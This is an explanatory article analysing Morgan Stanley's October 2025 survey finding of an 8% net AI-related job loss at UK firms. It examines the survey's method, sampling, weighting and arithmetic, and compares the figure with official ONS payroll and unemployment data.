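# Morgan Stanley's survey finding of an 8% net job loss from AI at UK firms

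## The study and how it was published

In an October 2025 survey by the American investment bank Morgan Stanley, British companies that had used artificial intelligence (AI) for at least a year reported that it had led to a net loss of 8% of their jobs over the previous twelve months. The net loss is the number of jobs lost because of AI minus the number added because of it. The survey also covered companies in the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. The United Kingdom had the largest net loss of the five countries, and the average across all five was 4%.

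The companies came from five industries that the bank's analysts expected AI to affect heavily. The 8% figure therefore does not apply to the British workforce as a whole, and it is based on what executives reported about their own firms.

Morgan Stanley wrote the study for investors, and the full report is not public. Most people who know the 8% figure got it from a Bloomberg news story, the bank's own summaries or a podcast. These accounts include different details, so it helps to know which one supports a given claim.

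### What the bank counted

The net job loss is eliminated jobs plus jobs not backfilled, minus AI-related new hires, as a percentage of jobs. Eliminated jobs are positions the firm says it removed because of AI. Jobs not backfilled are positions the firm says it left unfilled because of AI after the holder left. AI-related new hires are people the firm says it hired because of AI.

If a firm with 200 positions removes 12, leaves 14 empty and hires 10 people because of AI, its net loss is 16 positions, or 8%. It can leave the 14 positions empty without dismissing anyone. A firm of the same size that removed 16 positions and hired nobody would also report 8%, though the effect on its staff would be different.

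All of these terms depend on the firm's own view of the cause. An executive has to decide whether a post disappeared because of AI, weak sales or a mixture of reasons, and the published percentages rely on that judgement being correct.

### Who produced it

Three of the bank's analysts speak publicly about the study. Rachel Fletcher heads sustainability research for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from London. Bloomberg named her as one of the report's authors in a story that Insurance Journal reprinted. Stephen Byrd is the bank's global head of thematic and sustainability research, and Michelle Weaver is its US thematic and equity strategist. Thematic analysts follow a broad trend, such as AI or an ageing population, across many industries and try to work out which shares will gain or lose from it.

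AlphaWise, the unit of Morgan Stanley Research that gathers survey and other data for the bank's analysts, carried out the interviews. Morgan Stanley launched it in April 2008 to provide customised market research for hedge fund managers and other clients, according to Daily Research News Online's *Banks Add 'Alternative' Research (That's Us)* (2008). WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley's AlphaWise Uses Alt Data to Track Coronavirus* lists its main tools as web research, visualisation and market research.

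A later research report shows how investors were meant to use the results. In *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026) cite the British job losses in a chapter on European shares, as a sign that companies are already using AI to reduce labour costs. They consider this good for European shares at this early stage, because companies that cut headcount have tended to outperform those that add to it. On the front page, the bank discloses that it does business with companies it covers, and that this "could affect the objectivity of Morgan Stanley Research".

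That notice is no reason to think that anyone distorted the figure. The result went against what the bank had been telling its clients a few months earlier, as described below. But investors' interests did influence which industries the bank surveyed. It chose those where it thought AI could create the most value for companies, much of it through lower costs. A survey designed to measure British employment would have started from a different list of industries.

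### How the figure became public

Byrd and colleagues cite the original report as *AI Adoption and the Future of Work: Survey Results Highlight Surprising Depth of Impact*, dated 15 January 2026. The Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), which the bank issued in August, reports that the 935 interviews took place online in October 2025. The twelve months that executives were considering therefore ran from roughly October 2024 to October 2025, and the 8% figure predates every AI system released in 2026.

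The bank shared the study with Bloomberg, which reported the British result on 26 January 2026. The story in Insurance Journal opens with the claim that the UK is losing more jobs to AI than it is creating, and faster than its international peers. The survey doesn't support so broad a claim, because everyone in the sample worked for a firm that already used AI. Bloomberg did give the one-year condition and the five industries a few lines later. It also presented the survey alongside official unemployment and vacancy figures, which cover the whole economy and are independent of Morgan Stanley's interviews.

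Ten days later, on 5 February, the bank published its own summary, *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026). It reports the results for all the countries combined: 11% of jobs eliminated, another 12% left unfilled, 18% new hires and a net loss of 4%. It is a poor source for the British result, because its text does not give the 8% figure. The text also leaves the UK out of its list of surveyed countries, naming only the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. This appears to be a mistake, since the bank's other descriptions of the survey include the UK.

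The research report by Byrd and colleagues followed on 11 February and is available on the bank's website. It covers about 3,600 stocks, and only a few of its pages deal with the survey. Those pages give the 8% figure explicitly and include a chart of job losses and new hires for each country. For anyone without access to the January report, they are the best evidence of what the figure is based on.

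The same report contains a second figure on European jobs that is easy to confuse with the 8%. Morgan Stanley's stock analysts expected 37% of the European companies they follow to reduce their workforce because of AI over the next 12 to 24 months. The 8% is instead the net share of jobs that firms themselves reported losing over the past year.

On 20 February the bank discussed the British figure in a podcast for a general audience. In *AI at Work*, Fletcher (2026) said that the UK had the highest net job loss of the five countries. Most of the companies in the survey had been adopting AI for more than two years, so she considered the results "likely the most significant downside case" for jobs. She also said that "disentangling AI from macro forces remains challenging", since a weak economy can also reduce employment. She was more cautious about the cause than Morgan Stanley's article,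 saying that AI "contributed to" the elimination of 11% of jobs where the article had said that AI adoption "had led to" it.

A second survey, *AI Adoption and the Future of Work: Banks, Tech and Professional Services*, appeared on 11 May 2026. AlphaWise conducted 808 interviews for it in April, in the same five countries but in other industries. The Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing tells readers to ask their Morgan Stanley representative for a copy. News coverage of the second survey cited the 8% figure again. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses*, for example, calls the October interviews "Wave 1" and the April interviews "Wave 2", and reports that British firms again did worse than average.

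### What the bank had expected

The survey followed up a summer 2025 research note on the future of work, in which Morgan Stanley estimated what AI would be worth to the companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American firms. *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025), the bank's public summary of the note from September, puts the net benefit at $920 billion a year once companies have fully adopted AI. Agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little human oversight, would contribute $490 billion of this, and AI in physical form, such as humanoid robots, would contribute $430 billion. Byrd cautioned that full adoption would probably take many years.

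The 90% in the title, which has caused some confusion, is the share of occupations that AI would affect to some degree. On the bank's podcast Thoughts on the Market on 10 February 2026, Weaver explained that AI could automate or assist with some task within those occupations, and that the figure did not mean 90% of jobs would be lost or automated.

Morgan Stanley wrote in September that AI could have a net positive effect on employment growth. Its argument was mostly historical. Electrification and the internet had changed which jobs existed without reducing the number of people in work. Heather Berger, one of the bank's US economists, expected AI to automate some roles, enhance others and create new ones. She was "bullish" about employment in professions that did not yet exist. The bank thought robots would affect fewer occupations than agentic AI but would be more likely to displace the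 workers they affected.

The same note also gave reasons to expect cuts. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the main savings would come from lower payrolls, and listed the industries with the most to gain. Consumer staples distribution and retail, real estate management and transportation came first, with potential benefits above 100% of their forecast 2026 earnings. Health care equipment and services, autos and professional services also faced major change. The bank included five of these six industries in its October survey but did not include professional services until its April survey.

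Morgan Stanley asked about jobs in industries where it had already predicted large savings on staff. It still called the result unexpected in view of its earlier analysis, and Byrd said in the article of 5 February, "The magnitude of net job loss surprised us." He was referring to the 4% average for all five countries, which was half the British loss of 8%.

The survey weakens the earlier forecast less than the word "surprised" suggests. The forecast concerned employment in general over many years, while the survey covered a single year at firms that had adopted AI early. Berger's new professions may also appear at companies that did not exist in October 2025 or were not in the sample. The forecast was built around American companies, and the American firms in the survey reported a small net gain in jobs. However, the survey did count people hired because of AI, and in four of the five countries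 they were too few to offset the losses, which is at least a bad start for the optimistic view.

Byrd thought the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario for workforce impact", but he also called them an early warning, given how fast the technology was improving. He thought it was too early to say definitively that AI was one of the main forces behind recent labour market changes. In their February report, Byrd and his colleagues still held that AI would mostly rearrange the tasks within jobs. They pointed to American employment data from the 1990s, when programmers gained the largest share of jobs while secretaries and bookkeepers were among those who lost the most.

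Others at the bank were more cautious about whether AI was having a visible effect. Jean-Francois Ouvrard and Jens Eisenschmidt, two of its European economists, contributed a page on the euro area to the same report. Unemployment there was at a historic low of 6.2% in December 2025. They attributed a pickup in productivity to the business cycle and saw no structural change in the data so far, but acknowledged that the data might be late or too noisy. Another article on the bank's website, *AI and Jobs*, has the subtitle "Limited Disruption So Far".

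## Who was surveyed and how

Morgan Stanley describes the 935 people in its October 2025 survey only as corporate executives. The Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing gives more detail about the respondents to the second survey, in April 2026, calling them "C-suite professionals with detailed knowledge of their company's AI strategy and implementation" (the C-suite is a company's most senior management, such as the chief executive and the finance director). The Institute describes the April interviews as building on the October ones, so AlphaWise probably looked for the same kind of person both times, but the Institute does not confirm this.

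The bank reports its sample size as a number of interviews. Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* instead refers to "nearly 1,000 companies", which is correct only if every respondent worked for a different firm.

Charts by Byrd and colleagues divide the firms into six size bands, from fewer than 50 employees to more than 10,000. The head of a 30-person firm knows who left last year and why. An executive at a firm with 20,000 staff may know the total headcount but would have to estimate, or rely on other managers' reports, to say how many jobs were lost because of AI.

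Deciding what AI caused is harder at a firm of any size, because the executive has to judge what would have happened without it. Suppose a retailer installs software that reads invoices, its sales fall, and it decides not to replace four people who leave the accounts department. The executive in charge of AI might attribute all four lost posts to the software, while the finance director might blame the fall in sales. Respondents chosen because they know the AI strategy well know what the company installed, but they may also be inclined to see AI as the cause.

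Although the bank's February article omits the UK from its list of countries, both the Institute and Fletcher confirm that the survey covered it.

### The choice of industries

The five industries were consumer staples distribution and retail (which includes supermarkets), real estate management and development, transportation, health care equipment and services, and autos. The bank expected AI to create value in these industries and thought they were the ones it was most likely to affect significantly in the near term.

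The Institute says that analysts for both surveys also favoured industries where investors were especially interested in AI's effect on employment, so the bank was looking for job effects where its clients already suspected them. Fletcher told Bloomberg that the subject had "come up in a lot of our recent investor conversations", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Morgan Stanley's 2025 analysis measured AI's value by comparing its potential benefit with each industry's expected earnings. Fortune reported that semiconductors and hardware scored relatively low because those industries already spend little on labour relative to what they earn. For example, if a supermarket chain spends £12 of every £100 of sales on wages and makes £3 of profit, cutting the wage bill by a quarter would double its profit. The same cut at a chip company with the same wage bill and £30 of profit would raise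 profit by only 10%. Industries with large payrolls and thin profits therefore score higher, and their managers have the strongest reason to reduce staff.

This probably makes the job losses larger than they would be in an average industry, though it is hard to tell by how much. Some of the value that Morgan Stanley predicted depended on delivery drones, sidewalk robots and humanoids that assist hotel guests. These machines were still rare in October 2025, so they can't explain many of the jobs that firms said they had already lost.

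In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that British firms used AI most in finance and insurance and in professional and scientific services. Morgan Stanley's October survey covered none of these industries. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues analysed surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Their British data come from the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's monthly survey of about 2,500 UK business executives.

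### At least a year of AI use

The one-year rule excluded companies that did not use AI or had started using it in the spring of 2025. Most participating firms had used AI for more than two years, according to Fletcher.

To qualify for Morgan Stanley's survey, a firm needed to have started using AI by about October 2024. Yotzov and colleagues report that 61% of British firms in the Decision Maker Panel were using some form of AI between February and April 2025, rising to 71% between November 2025 and January 2026. If the bank defined AI in a similar way, its rule would have excluded roughly four in ten British firms, and probably more.

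The excluded firms also tend to be different kinds of employers. In the British data, companies that use AI are on average larger, more productive and higher-paying. Older companies and those with older directors use it less.

Leaving out firms that do not use AI raises the measured loss, because those firms have no AI of their own to replace staff. Suppose all the firms in an industry are the same size, and 60% of them qualify for the survey and lose 8% of their jobs, while the other 40% lose none. The industry as a whole then loses 4.8% of its jobs.

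Firms with longer experience of AI may also differ from recent adopters. *Why the biggest AI opportunity is still ahead* (Zentner and Wolfe, 2026) describes what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend money on reorganising work, improving their data and training staff, and see the financial benefits later. A firm in its third year with AI is more likely than a recent adopter to be able to manage with fewer people.

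Zentner and Wolfe, who work for Morgan Stanley's wealth management business, call the firms in the AlphaWise surveys "advanced AI adopters". The published selection rule doesn't establish that the firms were advanced, because it sets a minimum time using AI but no minimum level of use. A company that bought a few chatbot subscriptions in 2024 could apparently qualify. Zentner and Wolfe also cite a study of S&P 500 companies in which only about one-fifth had AI in production or deeply embedded in their processes in 2025, so if the surveyed firms really were advanced, they were unusual even among large companies.

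### Is this a worst case?

Byrd and Fletcher call the survey a likely worst case for jobs, and they have good reason to, given the sample. The loss across all British employers would almost certainly be smaller than 8%.

But "worst case" is the analysts' judgement, and they have not published a calculation showing that losses could not be higher. The survey would also miss some losses. A company that closed during the year could not take part, so if it closed because a competitor used AI to undercut it, its lost jobs would not count towards the 8%. Similarly, a retailer that replaces an outside call centre with a chatbot may not cut any of its own jobs, and the call centre's industry was not in the survey.

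The survey also leaves out new companies, which has the opposite effect. A firm founded in 2025 could not have used AI for a year by October, so the survey omits everyone it hired. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own surveys, noting that AI can raise employment at new firms and at firms that do not exist yet. The missing jobs at closed and new firms might cancel out, but we can't tell from the survey.

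The description also applies only to the year to October 2025. If the technology keeps improving, as Byrd expects, losses that looked like a worst case for that year could later become ordinary.

### Missing details

Searches of public sources did not find the question wording, the number of respondents in each country, the weighting method, the response rate or how AlphaWise checked respondents' identities. The January report for clients may contain some or all of these details, each of which could change how much weight the British figure deserves.

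The wording determines which jobs the percentages refer to. The bank writes of 11% of "jobs" being eliminated, and its charts are titled "Impact on Positions in the Last 12 Months", but Workplace Insight describes the British hiring figure as an increase in hiring "for AI-affected roles". Eight per cent of all the jobs at a company is a much larger number than 8% of the jobs that AI affects. The bank's own description supports the reading that the percentages refer to all jobs, but only the questionnaire could settle this. It would also show whether an executive at a British multinational was answering for staff in the UK or for the whole company.

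The number of British respondents affects how precise the 8% can be. An equal split of the 935 interviews among the five countries would give 187 in each. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the venture capital firm BOND, reproduces results from an earlier AlphaWise survey, published by Morgan Stanley in December 2024, in which 43% of the companies were American and 14% British. A 14% share of 935 would be about 131 interviews. The earlier survey covered only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so its country split is at best a rough guide to that of the October sample.

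Suppose the net change in jobs varied between British firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, meaning that many firms were roughly 20 points above or below the average. With 187 randomly chosen firms, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, so a reported net loss of 8% would be compatible with a true loss of 5% to 11%. With 131 firms, the margin would be about 3.4 points. The real spread is unknown, and the firms may not have been a random sample, which would add errors that this rough calculation leaves out.

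Splitting the British interviews equally among the five industries would give about 37 in each, with a margin of error of more than 6 points under the same assumption. These small samples may be why Byrd and colleagues combine the UK and Germany when they report European results by industry.

Weighting determines how much each firm's answer counts towards the average. In a sample of two firms, one might have 40 employees and lose 20% of its jobs (eight people), while the other has 10,000 employees and loses 1% (100 people). The average loss is 10.5% if both firms count equally, but about 1.1% if each counts in proportion to its workforce. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the second gives the share of jobs lost across the two firms. Because Morgan Stanley's sample ranges from tiny firms to very large ones, the choice of weighting could substantially affect the 8% figure.

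The response rate would help show whether participants were typical of the people AlphaWise approached. An executive whose firm has just reorganised around AI may be keener to take part than one whose firm has barely changed. Requiring firms to have used AI for a year would not remove this bias, since both firms could qualify.

### The risk of false respondents

Another problem with online surveys of senior executives is that some respondents may not be executives. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of narrow groups can attract a large share of impostors, and cite earlier research that put the share as high as 80%. Online panel companies often pay members for each survey they complete, so a member who guesses that a survey is meant for executives can claim to be one to qualify.

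The share of false respondents can be high even when most people are honest. For example, 10,000 panel members who answer the screening questions might include 100 real senior executives. If only 2% of the other 9,900 lie about their jobs, 198 impostors also get through and make up about two-thirds of the final sample. The problem gets worse as genuine respondents get rarer, and senior managers who know their company's AI strategy are rare.

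An impostor has no company to report on and has to invent the figures. A firm cannot eliminate fewer than zero jobs, so if the true number is close to zero, invented answers will tend to raise the average. The same is true of invented answers about hiring, so impostors could push the net loss in either direction. There is no obvious reason they would make the UK look worse than the United States unless they were more common in one country's sample.

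The surveys that Yotzov and colleagues use are also online, but the organisers take steps to prevent this. For the Decision Maker Panel, a team at the University of Nottingham telephones businesses and confirms each person's company and position before inviting them to join. Respondents are unpaid. The researchers have also compared the panel's answers on employment and sales with the companies' published accounts and found a close match. For the American survey, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify respondents' identities.

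Yotzov and colleagues are describing the advantages of their own method here, and they do not mention Morgan Stanley. It is unknown whether the problem affects the 8% figure. AlphaWise may have paid its respondents or recruited them through a panel, but it may equally have checked each person's employer and job title. There is no public evidence that any of the 935 respondents misrepresented who they were, but no checks that would rule this out have been publicly described.

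## How the 8% figure is calculated

The net figure comes from a simple formula:

net change = AI-related new hires − eliminated jobs − jobs not backfilled

For the UK, ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"* puts new hires at 15% and lost jobs at 23%. The 23% includes both eliminated jobs and jobs not backfilled, so the net change is 15% − 23% = −8%, which matches the headline 8% net job loss.

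For all five countries, however, the percentages that Morgan Stanley published give 18 − 11 − 12 = −5, but the bank reports −4.

### Rounding

Rounding can account for the missing point. If the exact figures were 18.4% new hires, 10.6% eliminated and 11.6% not backfilled, they would round to 18, 11 and 12, which give a net of −5. The exact net would be −3.8, which rounds to −4.

The country results suggest that this is what happened. The simple averages of the five countries' figures, as ITPro lists them, are 22.4% for jobs lost and 18.2% for new hires, a net loss of 4.2%, or 4% after rounding.

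That average counts every country equally. If the bank had weighted countries by the size of their workforces, the combined loss would have been between 1% and 3%, because the United States has roughly as many workers as the other four countries combined and its firms reported a net gain of 2%. A sample that was 43% American and 14% British, like AlphaWise's earlier one, would also have produced a loss of about 2% or 3% unless the bank adjusted for the uneven mix of countries.

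The 4% fits best with roughly equal numbers of interviews in each country, which would mean about 187 in the UK. But the bank could also have interviewed unequal numbers and weighted each country equally, so the 4% only suggests the size of the British sample.

Rounding hardly affects the UK figure. A published 8% means the exact figure is between 7.5% and 8.5%, a much narrower range than the likely sampling error.

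### What each part counts

A person whose job is eliminated may still work for the firm. Morgan Stanley reports that companies retrained 27% of their employees over the year and redeployed some staff. The formula does not account for people who move to another job. If a retailer eliminates a job in accounts and moves the clerk to customer service, an executive could count one eliminated job and no new hire, even though the retailer employs as many people as before.

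The survey's "job losses" include posts left unfilled after someone leaves, so the term is much broader than layoffs. Without those posts, the all-country figure would be a net gain of 7% (18 − 11) rather than a net loss.

The same is probably true of the UK. British firms hired 15% and lost 23%, so if at least 8 points of that 23% were unfilled posts, AI-related hiring matched or exceeded the jobs that firms eliminated. Unfilled posts made up about half of the losses across all five countries, and Fletcher described the British level as high, without giving a percentage. If hiring did match or exceed the eliminated jobs, the people who lost out in the UK were mainly those who would have filled the empty posts.

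Staff turnover limits how many jobs a firm can leave unfilled. If a fifth of a firm's staff leave during the year, it would have to leave three in five of their posts empty to avoid backfilling 12% of its jobs. That would be a severe cut in hiring for AI alone to have caused in one year, and some executives may have included posts they would have left empty anyway.

New hires are the hardest part to define. A machine-learning engineer clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a delivery driver does if the firm hired one because AI helped it win more orders. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that labour productivity gains from AI came mainly from innovation and higher demand. An executive may not think of staff hired to meet that demand as AI-related. If so, the Morgan Stanley survey misses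 some of the jobs that AI added and overstates the net loss. It could also understate the loss if firms describe ordinary technical recruits as AI hires because the label is fashionable.

Some effects don't fit into any of the three parts. If a company dropped plans to open a second office with 20 staff because software could do the work, those 20 jobs would not appear in the figure, because the company eliminated no existing job and had no departing worker to replace.

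### Dividing the credit and the blame

Many jobs disappear for several reasons, but the formula counts whole jobs. Suppose a firm loses ten jobs, and AI was 30% of the reason for each, with falling sales making up the rest. An executive would report zero jobs lost to AI if they counted only those where AI was the main cause, ten if they counted every job where AI played some part, and three if they counted 30% of each job. Without the questionnaire, it is unclear which count Morgan Stanley was asking for.

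The 8% figure is the difference between two larger numbers, so small changes in attribution have a big effect on it. Executives at the British firms said that AI removed or left empty 23 of every 100 jobs and added 15. If they had attributed two of the lost jobs to weak sales and credited AI with two more hires, the net loss would have been 4%. Equal changes in the opposite direction would have raised it to 12%.

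The formula also leaves out hiring and firing unrelated to AI. Suppose a firm with 200 staff reports a net loss of 16 jobs from AI but also hires 20 people for a new warehouse. Its AI figure is −8%, but it now employs 204 people, 2% more than before. Morgan Stanley blurs this distinction when it describes the all-country result as a "4% net decline in headcount". The formula gives only the change that executives attributed to AI, and total headcount at these firms could have changed by more or less.

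### Two ways to average

The 8% figure also depends on whether each firm counts equally or in proportion to its number of jobs, and Morgan Stanley has not published which method it used.

The example below uses two survey results, a net gain of 4% at firms with fewer than 50 employees and a net loss of 15% at firms with 501 to 1,000. The two firms in the example are invented.

| | Jobs at the start | Net change | Change in jobs |
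|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 40 | +4% | +1.6 |
| Large firm | 800 | −15% | −120 |
| Average if firms count equally | | −5.5% | |
| Average if jobs count equally | 840 | −14.1% | −118.4 |

Whether the choice raises or lowers the 8% is hard to guess. In the illustration, counting by jobs gives a larger loss. But the real sample includes firms with more than 10,000 employees, which would outweigh the others in a job-weighted average. If the largest British firms lost less than 8%, weighting by jobs would lower the figure.

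Baslandze and colleagues also found that AI's expected effects depend on company size. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to expect growth in technical jobs. When employment at large and small companies moves in opposite directions, how companies are weighted can change the size of the average and even turn a loss into a gain.

The 8% figure is easy to confuse with a "net balance" from S&P Global (2026), which found that the share of large enterprises reporting job reductions because of AI was 8 points higher than the share reporting gains. A net balance counts firms, not the number of jobs each one cut or added. If 20 firms out of 100 lose one job each and 12 firms add 50 each, the net balance is −8 even though total employment has risen by 580.

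### No comparison group

A researcher would normally estimate how many jobs AI removed by comparing firms that use it with similar firms that do not. Suppose supermarkets with AI cut their workforces by 8% over a year, while otherwise identical supermarkets without it cut theirs by 6%. AI would then account for about 2 percentage points of the reduction, and conditions that all the supermarkets faced would account for the other 6.

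Morgan Stanley's survey relies on the executives' own judgement of what AI changed. Nobody can check that judgement against firms without AI, because the survey left such firms out.

That judgement was also difficult to make that year because large companies around the world were shrinking. S&P Global reports that 83% of the companies in its S&P Global 1200 index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concludes that AI alone cannot explain the reductions. When surveyed about AI, an executive at a shrinking firm may attribute job losses to it that had other causes.

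### Comparison with unemployment and UK payrolls

The 8% is not a rise in unemployment. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two. The unemployment rate is their share of everyone who is working or looking for work. When someone retires or moves to another employer and is not replaced, the firm has one fewer job but that person does not become unemployed, although there is one fewer opening for people looking for work.

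The overall unemployment rate was 5.1% in August to October 2025, up from a year earlier (ONS, 2025). It was 4.7% in June to August 2026, slightly lower than a year before, according to ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026).

The UK did not lose 8% of its jobs. The ONS counts employees across the country using the payroll records that employers send to HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. In November, it estimated that the UK had 30.2 million payrolled employees in October 2026 (ONS, 2026), and 8% of that is about 2.4 million people.

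The number of payrolled employees actually fell by 74,000, or 0.2%, between February 2025 and February 2026, according to ONS figures from April 2026 cited in Workplace Journal's *Job market softens as payrolls and vacancies fall* (2026). A loss of 2.4 million would be more than 30 times as large. Pound Sterling Live mentions the 74,000 fall in the same article as Morgan Stanley's results, so readers may compare the two.

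The 74,000 figure is a revision of an estimate from a month earlier, when ONS (2026) put the fall over the same twelve months at 49,000. Such revisions are routine because the first estimate for a month uses about 85% of the payroll information and the next uses 98% to 99% (ONS, *Earnings and employment from Pay As You Earn Real Time Information, UK*, 2026).

Executives answered the survey in October 2025 about the previous year, and the period covered by the 74,000 fall reported in April overlaps with only about eight months of that year. A better comparison is the fall between October 2024 and October 2025, which ONS puts at 149,000 payrolled employees, or 0.5%. This is twice the April figure, but 2.4 million is still about 16 times as large. ONS provisionally estimates a fall of 95,000 over the following year, to October 2026.

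Payroll records count people, whereas Morgan Stanley asked about positions, and one person can hold two jobs. The ONS has a separate count of jobs, based mainly on business surveys, which also includes the self-employed. It shows 36.6 million jobs in September 2025, 115,000 fewer than a year earlier. Self-employed jobs fell by 201,000, so employee jobs must have risen slightly. This is even harder to reconcile with a large national loss, but ONS (2026) considers the payroll records more reliable for employees and notes that annual corrections have lowered the jobs count in recent years.

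None of this shows that the surveyed firms gave wrong answers. The official figures cover all employers, including those that do not use AI, and reflect hiring and firing for every reason. An 8% loss at firms employing about 1.9 million people would equal the entire national fall of 149,000 jobs. Those firms would have only around 6% of the country's payrolled employees, so heavy losses at a limited group of firms could easily fit within the official total.

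The job losses would be much harder to reconcile with the national total if the 8% applied to everyone, because employers would have had to create about 2.3 million other jobs in the same year for the total to fall by only 149,000. Growth in one industry could hide large losses in another, but the later payroll data show no sign of a fall on that scale in any of the main industries. In the year to October 2026, the changes ONS reports for these industries ranged from a 2.7% fall in accommodation and food services to a 2.2% rise in administrative and support services. Wholesale and retail, which overlaps with one of Morgan Stanley's five industries, lost the most people, 79,000, but the ONS figures do not separate losses due to AI from those due to higher wage costs or weak sales.

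## Results by country

Firms in four of the five countries reported a net job loss from AI. The loss was largest in the UK, at 8%, followed by Japan at 7%. Only American firms reported a net gain.

| Country | Jobs lost | AI-related new hires | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | unclear | unclear | −2% |
| US | 17% | 19% | +2% |

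The figures for jobs lost (including jobs not backfilled) and new hires come from ITPro. HRD's *Global AI job shake-up* gives the same UK figures. A summary of Irina Anghel's original Bloomberg story lists the net results for all five countries.

The British net loss of 8% was twice the all-country average of 4%, but that average includes the UK. The other four countries had a simple average net loss of 2.75%, so the British rate was nearly three times theirs. HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows* understates the difference by describing the British figure as "around double the average reported elsewhere".

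Morgan Stanley wrote in its February article that the biggest negative impacts "are expected for Europe". If this refers to the past year, it leaves out Japan, whose net loss of 7% was larger than the 6% average for the UK and Germany, the only European countries in the survey.

### The conflicting figures for Australia

ITPro reports the same figures for Australia as for Germany, 24% of jobs lost and 20% new hires, which would make Australia's net loss 4%. Anghel's figure is 2%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because ITPro's figures imply a net loss of at least 3% (23.5 − 20.5), while a loss reported as 2% could be at most 2.5% before rounding.

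The other accounts do not show whether Anghel's or ITPro's figure is correct. Parisi (2026), in *AI is replacing more jobs in the UK than in other countries*, confirms that Australia had a net loss but does not give its size. The all-country average doesn't help either, because if the five countries count equally, the average loss rounds to 4% with both Anghel's figure (3.8%) and ITPro's (4.2%).

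The 2% figure is more likely to be right. Morgan Stanley gave the study to Bloomberg directly, and ITPro's figures for the other four countries all match Bloomberg's net results. ITPro reports Germany and Australia together in one short sentence and could easily have repeated the German numbers by mistake. The summary of Anghel's story could also contain an error, so the Australian result is the least certain of the five.

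### Hiring and job losses

One country's net loss can be larger than another's because its firms lost more jobs, hired fewer people, or both. The table below splits the UK's gap with three other countries into these two parts, in percentage points. A negative number means British firms did better on that part.

| UK compared with | Gap in net change | Due to more jobs lost | Due to fewer new hires |
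|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Germany | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| US | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Hiring accounts for the whole gap with Germany. British firms lost slightly fewer jobs than German ones, but AI led them to hire far fewer people. If they had hired at the German rate, their net loss would have been 3% instead of 8%.

Hiring probably also explains most of the gap with Australia. If ITPro's Australian figure for hiring is right and its figure for jobs lost is wrong, hiring explains five of the six percentage points. If the figure for jobs lost is right and the hiring figure is wrong, Australian firms hired 22%, and hiring explains more than the whole gap.

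A British firm with 200 jobs and average survey results would lose 46 jobs and hire 30 people, leaving it with 184. An American firm of the same size would lose 34 jobs and hire 38 people, leaving it with 204. Larger losses at the British firm account for 12 of the 20 jobs' difference, and weaker hiring accounts for the other 8.

Most press coverage attributed the UK's position to hiring alone. Insurance Journal, reprinting Bloomberg, reported that British firms had cut or left unfilled about a quarter of their roles, "similar to peers in other countries", but were much less likely to increase hiring. HRreview wrote that the UK differed from the other countries because of weaker job creation. eWeek's *UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses* (2026) also described British job losses as broadly similar to those elsewhere.

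Lower hiring explains why the UK's net job loss was larger than the average. Across all five countries, firms lost about 23% of their jobs, the same as in the UK, but hired 18%, three points more than British firms did. Lower hiring also explains the UK's gap with Germany and Japan. It does not fully explain the gap with the United States, the country the press most often used as a contrast. If British firms had hired at the American rate, they would still have had a net loss of 4%, while American firms had a net gain of 2%.

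The United States is the exception on job losses, at 17%, compared with 23% or 24% in Britain, Japan and Germany. CHRO Association's *UK job cuts signals AI productivity outpacing workforce transitions* states that job displacement was similar across all the countries, which is inconsistent with the lower American figure.

Fletcher said that AI-related hiring drove the American net gain, but American firms' hiring was not unusually strong. German firms hired slightly more, 20% against 19%, and still had a net loss of 4%. With Germany's job losses, the American firms would have had a net loss of 5%. The American firms differed in losing fewer jobs, and the public accounts of the survey do not explain why.

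Total job losses at British firms were about average, so the high level of unfilled posts that Fletcher mentioned would mean that these firms eliminated fewer existing jobs than average. For example, if they left 14% of jobs unfilled, they would have eliminated 9%, compared with 11% across all five countries.

### Productivity

Executives also estimated how much AI had raised their firms' productivity. The published country averages vary much less than the job results. Insurance Journal reports an average gain of 11.5% for the UK and virtually the same gain for the US. Fletcher puts the US gain at 10.8%. Morgan Stanley's article ranks Australia highest and Germany lowest, but its text gives no figure for either.

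The British figure of 11.5% is uncertain because it is also the average for all five countries, according to both Fletcher and Morgan Stanley. Fletcher puts the gain at European firms at 10% to 11%. If she meant 10% in one of the two European countries and 11% in the other, the UK's figure was about 11%, as HRreview reports, and Bloomberg may have used the all-country average by mistake. If she meant British and German firms together, the UK could have been at 11.5% and Germany at about 10%. The difference for the UK is only half a point, and British and American firms reported similar gains either way.

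Australia's lead was probably small too. If the UK was at 11.5%, the United States at 10.8% and Germany no higher than the United States, Australia and Japan must have averaged at least 12.2% for the five-country average to be 11.5%. This assumes the average weights each country equally.

The same HRD article describes a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which only 14% of Australian respondents said they had already seen revenue gains from AI, compared with 30% worldwide. This does not necessarily conflict with Morgan Stanley's Australian result, because a firm can become more productive without selling more, and Australian business as a whole may be well behind the experienced AI users in Morgan Stanley's sample.

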